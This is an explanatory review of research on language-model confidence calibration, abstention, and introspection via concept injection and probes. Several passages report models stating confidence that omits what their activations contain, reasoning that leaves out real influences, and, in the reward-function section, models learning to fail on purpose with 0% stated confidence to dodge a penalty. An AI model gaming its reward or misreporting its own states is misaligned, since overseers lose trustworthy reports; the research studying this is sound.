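The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model already produces for each word of its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took these probabilities from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as it answered four-option factual questions. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the network's scores by a constant, 4.1, before converting them to probabilities. (With only two options, this would turn 98% into 72%.) After the correction, ECE was 0.046 and AUROC was 0.90.

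Word probabilities are less useful for open answers, because they measure how likely the wording is. A model with no doubt about the drug might still split its probability between "nitrofurantoin" and the brand name "Macrobid". Many developers also withhold these probabilities from outside users. For longer reasoning, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) describes a small network trained to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a right answer, using only the confidence at each token. The network did better than simple summaries of the same figures, but it needed examples already marked right or wrong, and the main experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

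Researchers can also show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). It uses the probability that the model gives to the reply "true" as the estimate, and requires another pass through the model. They found that models could judge their own answers with some reliability. They also trained an extra output, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", to estimate whether a model could answer a question before it attempted an answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that neither P(True) nor P(IK) is a probability of being right until someone has recalibrated it on answers marked right or wrong.

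Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, measures whether a model gives the same answer again. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, ran each question ten times and had another model group the answers that meant the same thing. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers give 0. Eight votes for nitrofurantoin and two for metronidazole give 0.72, and an even split gives 1. In their experiment this took about 14 times as many tokens as simply asking the model for an answer and a confidence. The method also misses any mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0 too.

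Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, takes a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot. Its main weakness is that the stated values vary little. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models gave the same few high values to right and wrong answers.

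A trained probe adds almost no computation when the model runs, but training it requires thousands of answers marked right or wrong, as well as access to the network's internals. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites a comparison by Orgad and colleagues in which, for one model and one set of questions, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 and asking the model reached 0.74. The same researchers found that their probes transferred poorly to other kinds of question.

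### Whether longer reasoning helps

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They seemed well calibrated on older, easier benchmarks but did badly on harder ones.

Easy questions can hide overconfidence. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0 on questions it gets right 90% of the time and 0.5 on questions it gets right 40% of the time, although its stated confidence doesn't track its reliability in either case. The four models behaved somewhat like this, with ECE rising as accuracy fell, though the link was weakest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

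Mei and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy barely rose and ECE rose considerably more. They summarise their results as showing that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but calibration improved on average across their five benchmarks. More reasoning seems to help when it leads the model to the answer, but when the model lacks the relevant fact, it may only make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

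The researchers also had models reread their earlier reasoning in a fresh session and look for flaws. In one example, a model that had given the wrong year for an artist's commission lowered its confidence from 75% to 20%. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude.

Podolak and Verma measured discrimination and got a more favourable result. They put 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how long it reasoned, adding "Wait," whenever it would have stopped early. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56, barely above chance, with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy also rose, but this does not explain the whole gain. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, close to the 0.89 of semantic entropy.

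The model was still overconfident. With reasoning, its average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell only to about 80% for wrong ones. Longer reasoning can therefore make confidence more useful for spotting mistakes while leaving the percentages far too high.

A separate model given only the chain of thought could produce very similar confidence figures. Podolak and Verma conclude that the original model has no hidden estimate of its confidence, and that the percentage summarises the alternatives it considered in writing. Their results support only the weaker claim that this model could not state a good estimate without writing first. They did not examine the model's activations, so they could not tell whether those contained an estimate.

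### A forecaster's probes and its stated odds

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about news events after reading retrieved articles. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would turn out right, then compared the best probe with the model's stated probability.

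The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 against 0.093. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. But the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758.

For this model, the probe is weak evidence of knowledge that the stated odds lack. The probe had learned from marked forecasts how often the model was right, while the stated figures had received no such correction. Anyone with the same marked forecasts could make a table that converts "93%" into 70% and "75%" into 44%. The table would correct much of the miscalibration without any access to the activations, though it would leave AUROC unchanged because the forecasts would stay in the same order.

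GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, provides better evidence. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. The probe kept its advantage when Sarfati and colleagues removed chains of thought that had already stated a probability, which it could have picked up. No table for converting stated confidence into better-calibrated figures could close that gap, so the activations contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not convey. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated than the stated confidence, but its advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones was not statistically clear after a similar check.

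Results from the forecasting models also suggest that confidence does not have to come from written exploration. Probes on the 8B model did about as well at the end of the prompt as after the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues also forced a 32B version to answer at once by giving it an empty reasoning block. Its stated confidence hardly changed and had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after full reasoning. It gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and full reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

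The task may explain the difference from Podolak and Verma's result. The smaller forecaster answered about 90% of questions correctly when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% when they did not. A model could estimate its chances well just from whether the articles contain a strong candidate answer, without writing anything.

A probe can also reveal influences that the chain of thought leaves out. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time and found 460 cases in which this changed the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, but the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these.

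### What a guessing rate measures

Another kind of test counts how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In AA-Omniscience, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions, lets them decline to answer, and reports how often they guessed on the questions they could not answer correctly.

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and refusals, so it measures how readily a model guesses, not how well calibrated it is. A model that guessed every time would score 100%, even if it labelled each guess "10% sure" and was right about a tenth of the time.

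A low rate does not prove self-knowledge either. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and declines 80 of them at random. Of the 20 it answers, it gets 12 right and 8 wrong. Its rate is 8 / (8 + 80), or about 9%, even though it declined questions without regard to whether it would get them right. A lower rate may therefore mean that a model is better at recognizing which questions it would get wrong, or only that it declines more questions.

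### Why rewarding only right answers leads to overconfidence

If the reward in training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 99% confidence or 20%. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that such training gives the model no signal about how confident it should be.

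The same reward encourages guessing, because a model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it declines. Kalai and colleagues, whose proposal Moon tested, suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline.

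Rewarding a model for right answers does not correct its existing habit of stating high confidence, though it does not encourage that habit either. As a side effect, the training can make stated confidence a worse guide to whether an answer is right. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that this kind of training raised the mathematics accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41% to 57%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.58 to 0.45, meaning that its wrong answers tended to carry slightly higher confidence than its right ones.

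### Making honest confidence pay

Damani and colleagues proposed a remedy called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

R = z − (c − z)²

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. If it is right, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)², and if it is wrong, the reward is −c². The average reward is therefore

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p. If p is 0.6, a model that states 60% scores 0.36 on average, while one that states 90% scores 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. A model that states its true probability scores p² on average, which grows as its answers improve, so it is still rewarded for finding the right answer.

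The Brier penalty would not work alone, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right that stated 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that giving the penalty more weight than the reward for correctness creates the same problem. If the penalty counts double, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and says so would score 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, but it could score zero by failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence. They found that models can learn to do this on ordinary datasets.

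Wang and colleagues compared these kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. The table gives averages for mathematics, which the training covered, and for general questions, which it did not.

| Training | ECE: mathematics | ECE: general | AUROC: mathematics | AUROC: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
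| The same, after preparatory training | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The Brier penalty more than halved the calibration error in mathematics without reducing accuracy. On general questions, the error was still too large for users to rely on the stated percentages. Lee and Lee got weaker results with Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy in mathematics was about two points lower than when it was rewarded only for right answers, and its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.54.

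One reason for the shortfall is that a model learns about a confidence level only by trying it. A model that gives 95% confidence in 99 of every 100 answers rarely gets feedback showing that 40% would have been rewarded more. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. After RLCR training, their model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

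Their solution is the preparatory training in the last row of the table. They ran each question 50 times and set a target for each response halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model was right in 30 of the 50 runs, its right responses got a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it practised the whole range before the reward training began.

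Fan and colleagues reserved two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and used their relative probability as the confidence estimate instead of asking the model to write a number. This estimate can vary smoothly, and developers can train it directly instead of through a reward. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code than with the other methods they tested, which included RLCR. The approach is somewhat less convenient because the confidence no longer appears in the model's text.

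### Do models act on their confidence?

Even a good confidence estimate is of little use if it doesn't affect whether the model answers. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this effect by asking GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, measured from word probabilities, predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty or features of the question's wording did. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

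GPT-4o did not use the information in its word probabilities very well. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its word probabilities predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.90, so a simple cut-off on them should have done much better. The prompt may have contributed to the poor result, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

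To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model whose activations they could alter. They took 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and subtracted the average activations for the low-confidence answers from the average for the high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% of the time at the strongest high-confidence setting.

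This is the best causal evidence that confidence drives abstention, but the experiment may not isolate confidence. Kumaran and colleagues ranked the answers by the gap between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining. The pattern they extracted may therefore encode a preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer, and adding that preference would by itself reduce abstentions. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, but it also counted the probability of abstaining as part of confidence.

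Other experiments varied the penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the penalty rose, so their scores collapsed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Moon tested whether 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters follow a stated confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The offered reply therefore affected abstention much more than the threshold did.

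Poor confidence estimates do not fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether they would give it under a stated threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models respond to thresholds more, though not accurately. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. Kumaran and colleagues also got models to abstain more at higher thresholds, but their original prompt barely worked for Gemma, and they had to choose the best of 20 paraphrases. The evidence fits the view that confidence affects a model's general tendency to abstain, without the model reliably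 calculating whether an answer is worth the risk.

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, studied a related decision, whether to answer alone or call a tool. They let nine open-weight reasoning models work on a problem, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. The doubtful sentence raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the confident one. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

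Most of the models' changed decisions were not improvements. A change was an improvement if the model called the tool for a problem it would fail alone, or answered alone when it could solve the problem. A median of 42% of changes were improvements, only two percentage points more than if the models had picked the problems at random. Because the researchers wrote the inserted sentences, the experiment shows that models act on expressions of confidence, but not that they have any confidence of their own. There was faint evidence that they do when no sentence was inserted, because the models then called the tool more often on problems they would have failed, by a median of 5.6 percentage points.

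Agolli argues that an agent should not always obey its own doubts, even when they are usually right. In his invented example, a reliable critic warns against 1,000 of an agent's conclusions. The agent uses an internal signal to choose 140 to keep, and 95 of those rest on sound reasoning. Its self-assessment, which cannot use that signal, judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly but rejects 101 of the 140. Discarding those 101 would lose 57 sound conclusions and only 44 unsound ones. No study has shown that a current model has a signal its self-assessment cannot use, but the example supports using low confidence to trigger a check rather than to delete an answer automatically.

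### What would settle the question

Much of the detailed evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, or from models released by early 2025. A better study would put the same questions to current frontier models, including kinds of question that their confidence training did not cover. It would compare probes, stated confidence, word probabilities and agreement among samples, recalibrating each on the same marked answers so that the probe had no unfair advantage. If the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, the model would contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence does not reflect. For closed models, only the developers could run the full comparison.

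To show that confidence drives decisions, researchers could repeat the Gemma experiment with a pattern taken from questions that offered no option to abstain. Saxena and Upadhyay also suggest replacing their planted sentence with a real estimate, for example from a probe. A model that uses its confidence well should ask for help mainly on problems it would fail, and more often as mistakes become more serious. If it asked just as often on problems it could solve, developers would have to leave the decision to software outside the model, using a threshold set for each task. Moon's results suggest that these thresholds would need care too, because one calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than offering the models the words "I abstain".

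## Can a model detect and name its own internal states?

Researchers can check a model's confidence by grading its answers, but they normally don't know the correct answer for a report such as "I notice a thought about the sea". In concept injection, they choose which concept to inject into the model, so they can compare its report with that concept.

### How to inject a concept

To make his concept vectors, Lindsey took 50 random words, such as "bread", "oceans" and "secrecy". He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. These activations encode bread, but also things that any such prompt would produce, such as the fact that a user wants an explanation. Subtracting the average activations for other words removes most of what the prompts have in common:

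v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations at the same layer in an unrelated conversation:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the normal activation and α is the injection strength. Suppose an activation is two numbers. If the bread prompt gives (5, 2) and the other prompts average (3, 3), the bread vector is the difference, (2, −1). Injecting it at a strength of 2 adds (4, −2), which changes a normal activation of (0, 4) to (4, 2).

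In this second conversation, a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials. He asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues while the model replies. In control trials, the conversation is the same but the researcher injects nothing.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

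### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made the injected concept dominate its reply. With "vegetables" injected at high strength, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In other failures, it mentioned the concept while denying that it had detected one. With "ocean" injected, one reply read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

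An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because the claim lets it bring up the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore told the model to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of trials.

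The explanation beforehand mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Lindsey's second experiment tested whether a model could tell an injected concept from the text in front of it. He injected an unrelated word while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. Every model he tested did both far better than chance, so the injection had not just made them misread the text. But this is weaker evidence of introspection, because the model could name the word correctly if the injection simply made it more likely to say that word.

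In the third experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, for example "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It normally said the word was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, from when it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.

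Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with activations from before it, rather than just reread the words. This is a more natural use of internal information than spotting a researcher's injection, because users do sometimes write part of a model's reply. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1 it peaked at a layer slightly past the middle, which suggests that the mechanism is separate from the one that detects injected thoughts.

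In the fourth experiment, Lindsey asked models to write out a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. Their activations matched the aquarium vector more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums, but the match was usually above normal in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative sentence had much less effect. Lindsey notes that models may not need introspection to control their activations in this way.

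The newest model in these experiments was Opus 4.1, which predates Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% rate may not describe current models.

### A default "no" and how an injection overrides it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) examines how open-weight models detect injected concepts, mainly using Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. At the study's usual settings, the model detected about 39% of injections, with no false alarms. The rate varied widely between concepts and was 97% for "trees" but 0% for "monuments".

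Researchers split the network's feed-forward computations into features and found two groups that affect the model's answer. "Gate" features, in later layers, push the model to answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers just after the injection, each respond to certain kinds of change. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite, while others respond to many concepts. Together they suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

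To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate values into runs with no injection, the model falsely reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The evidence carriers are harder to identify. There are hundreds of thousands of candidates, and removing the highest-ranked ones lowered detection only a little.

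This mechanism is more complicated than a general push towards answering "yes". If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, adding a vector and adding its opposite could not both cause detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B, and injected A − B and B − A separately. The model detected both in 23.3% of pairs.

The ability appeared only after post-training. Before that, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model is OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. In that model, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, did not help. The ability emerged with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

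Macar and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned version of OLMo various kinds of extra training. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so a negative figure means the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none than when there was one.

| Extra training | Detection minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
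| Imitating the better replies only | −13.5 |
| DPO with better and worse replies swapped | −21.8 |

The pairs of replies used in direct preference optimization (DPO) did not have to cover any particular subject. Nobody knows why learning to prefer one reply to another should help a model detect changes to its activations. The gain was small, and even after DPO, OLMo both detected and named the concept in only 7% of trials.

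Post-training also hides part of the ability. Training models to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern behind Gemma's refusals and used a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

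A false-alarm rate of 7.3% is modest when half the trials contain an injection. If one trial in a hundred contained one, only about 8% of the modified model's alarms would be correct.

Another method avoided this drawback. The researchers trained a single constant vector on 400 concepts and added it to the network. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They conclude that models can detect injected concepts much better than they normally show. That is plausible, partly because the vector helped even with concepts injected at later layers than the vector itself. But they trained the vector on the same sentences that count as success, so it may have added to the model's ability as well as revealing it.

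### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open-weight models, by injecting 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms. Neither named the concept correctly in more than 14% at any layer.

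Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes should have been related to it, for example "cake" for "bread". Instead, they tended to name common, concrete, pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming without changing detection much. In one experiment, run only on Qwen, they stopped injecting the concept at the end of the question. Detection stayed about the same, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came as late as 43 words in. These results suggest that the model first detects an anomaly, then either outputs a default word or keeps writing until the continuing injection pushes it to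 the right one.

This objection may apply to Claude too. Lindsey counted a detection only if Claude reported it before mentioning the concept, but the injection was still running when Claude named the concept. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which don't represent any known concept. Claude detected these less often, and the words it offered for them had no discernible pattern, so he suspects it made them up. A version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, in which it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

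Even detection needs careful controls, because a raw detection rate includes some answers that have nothing to do with introspection. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself, so they discarded those layers in their later experiments. At one of the better settings, the injected model still said yes 29% of the time when they asked whether it now felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself than to any of these control questions, so they still conclude that it detects something.

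Kulveit and colleagues found evidence that a model can access some of the content of an injected concept. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then asked about it afterward. Any information about the injection had to come from activations stored from that first part. The model had to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled each time. Because the answer was a digit, a greater tendency to say the injected word, such as "death", would not help the model choose correctly.

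The researchers read the model's choice from an intermediate layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step early. With the best prompt, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry.

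Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Kulveit and colleagues accept the point. Identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. The model may have matched a leftover trace of "death" to the list, as it would if the word had appeared earlier in the conversation.

In their prompting experiments, an explanation of how AI introspection could work greatly raised this model's detection rate. But the most accurate condition asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and padded the prompt with meaningless filler text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. So the explanation does not reliably help models to introspect, and a low score with one prompt is weak evidence of what a model can detect with another.

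### Injected concepts and obsessive prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections, but ask what exactly the models are detecting. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone. For example, they told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi.

The models first chose between two answers, an injected thought or nothing unusual. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with very few false alarms, much as Claude had. But they also reported an injected thought when the only change was the obsessive prompt. That mistake is understandable, since the prompt had pushed the model towards a concept and "injected thought" was the closest available answer.

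Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the first test but failed this one. These models apparently detected something unusual without identifying its source.

The gates in Gemma fit this explanation, because anything that suppressed them would make the model more likely to say yes. Macar and colleagues ruled out the simplest version, in which the model responds only to the size of the injected vector, but nothing in the circuit they describe obviously represents tampering with the network.

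Kulveit and colleagues say they do not know whether the signal they found would pass the three-option test. One of their results suggests it might not. Some of their prompts told the model that researchers had changed its weights, the permanent settings it learned in training, when they had actually changed its activations. The model detected the change about as well as it did with an accurate description, so it apparently could not tell which they had changed.

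Singh and colleagues accept that the three-option test is limited in what it can show, because a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from. A person can likewise have a tune in her head and be unable to say whether she heard it or remembered it.

They also criticise experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model text that contradicted a fact it had learned, for example by naming Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer and sorted the results into three groups. The model then learned from examples to predict which group a new case belonged to, apparently by detecting its own conflicting beliefs.

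Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the two names alone, without the misleading text and before any layer of the model had processed them. On one of the measures for Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. Some property of the names, perhaps how common they are, was enough to predict the label. The model might still have been detecting its own beliefs, but it could have done as well using only the names.

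### Smaller models and other kinds of change

Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested a wider range of changes on eight open-weight models with up to about 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered part of its computation, for example by scaling activations or setting some to zero, then asked it whether anything had changed.

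He compared the answers with three controls: runs with no change, runs with a random change, and judgments that an unaltered copy of the model made from the visible text alone. For the most carefully calibrated model, the random change disturbed the output about as much as the real one.

Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model's reports distinguished real changes from no change better than chance. The pooled AUROC in the main experiment was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes got all 200 of its test trials right, so the test was sensitive enough. The information was also present in the models without this training, since a probe on their activations detected the change 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another.

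A model's yes-or-no answer may leave out information it has about its own activations. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial, but it tended to state lower confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations (AUROC 0.647). Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B. When these models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more than in control trials, before the last layers shifted the answer back to "no".

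Ferrara's result does not contradict the positive results, since his models were smaller and most of his changes did not add a concept. But it shows that an overseer can't assume a model will report a change just because its activations contain clear evidence of it.

### When the question changes the state

Developers also ask models to rate their own states, for instance in AI welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, checked whether such ratings match the model's activations. They studied eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters across 100 conversations each. At every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question so it could not affect later turns.

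They also trained a probe for each state and read it twice, over the model's last reply before the question and at the moment the model began its rating. A first reading one standard deviation higher went with a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the second reading. Over a conversation, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of these states rose.

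The question about feelings itself changed the model's activations. Probe readings shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much, so the mention of feelings did not cause the change.

The ratings do have some connection to internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations along the direction for happiness or another state, its rating of that state moved the right way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the connection was not specific to the state being rated. The rating was more closely linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself also tended to rise and fall with its rating of the user.

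Some of the link found after the question is asked may come from the probe picking up the number the model is about to give. The probes may also measure the tone of the model's writing more than any inner state. Even so, a happiness rating that doesn't match the tone of the reply just before it is a poor measure of anything that lasted through the conversation.

Larger models in the study did not do better on the main measures. There is little evidence on newer models. Martorell and Bianchi cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports that the models' ratings of their own sentiment correlated at most moderately with probe readings. Anthropic took those readings after the question, so they do not show what the models' states were before it.

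### Training a model to report plain facts about itself

A happiness rating has no agreed right answer, so in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report facts about their internals that do have one. Proprioception is people's ability to sense where their limbs are without looking.

Many language models contain groups of small sub-networks called experts, and at each layer a router chooses a few of them for each token. Geiping asked models questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer appears nowhere in the text, and with 256 experts per layer, random guessing would be right less than 0.4% of the time. Other questions were about which word the model had ranked third most likely to come next, or how uncertain it had been at a given point.

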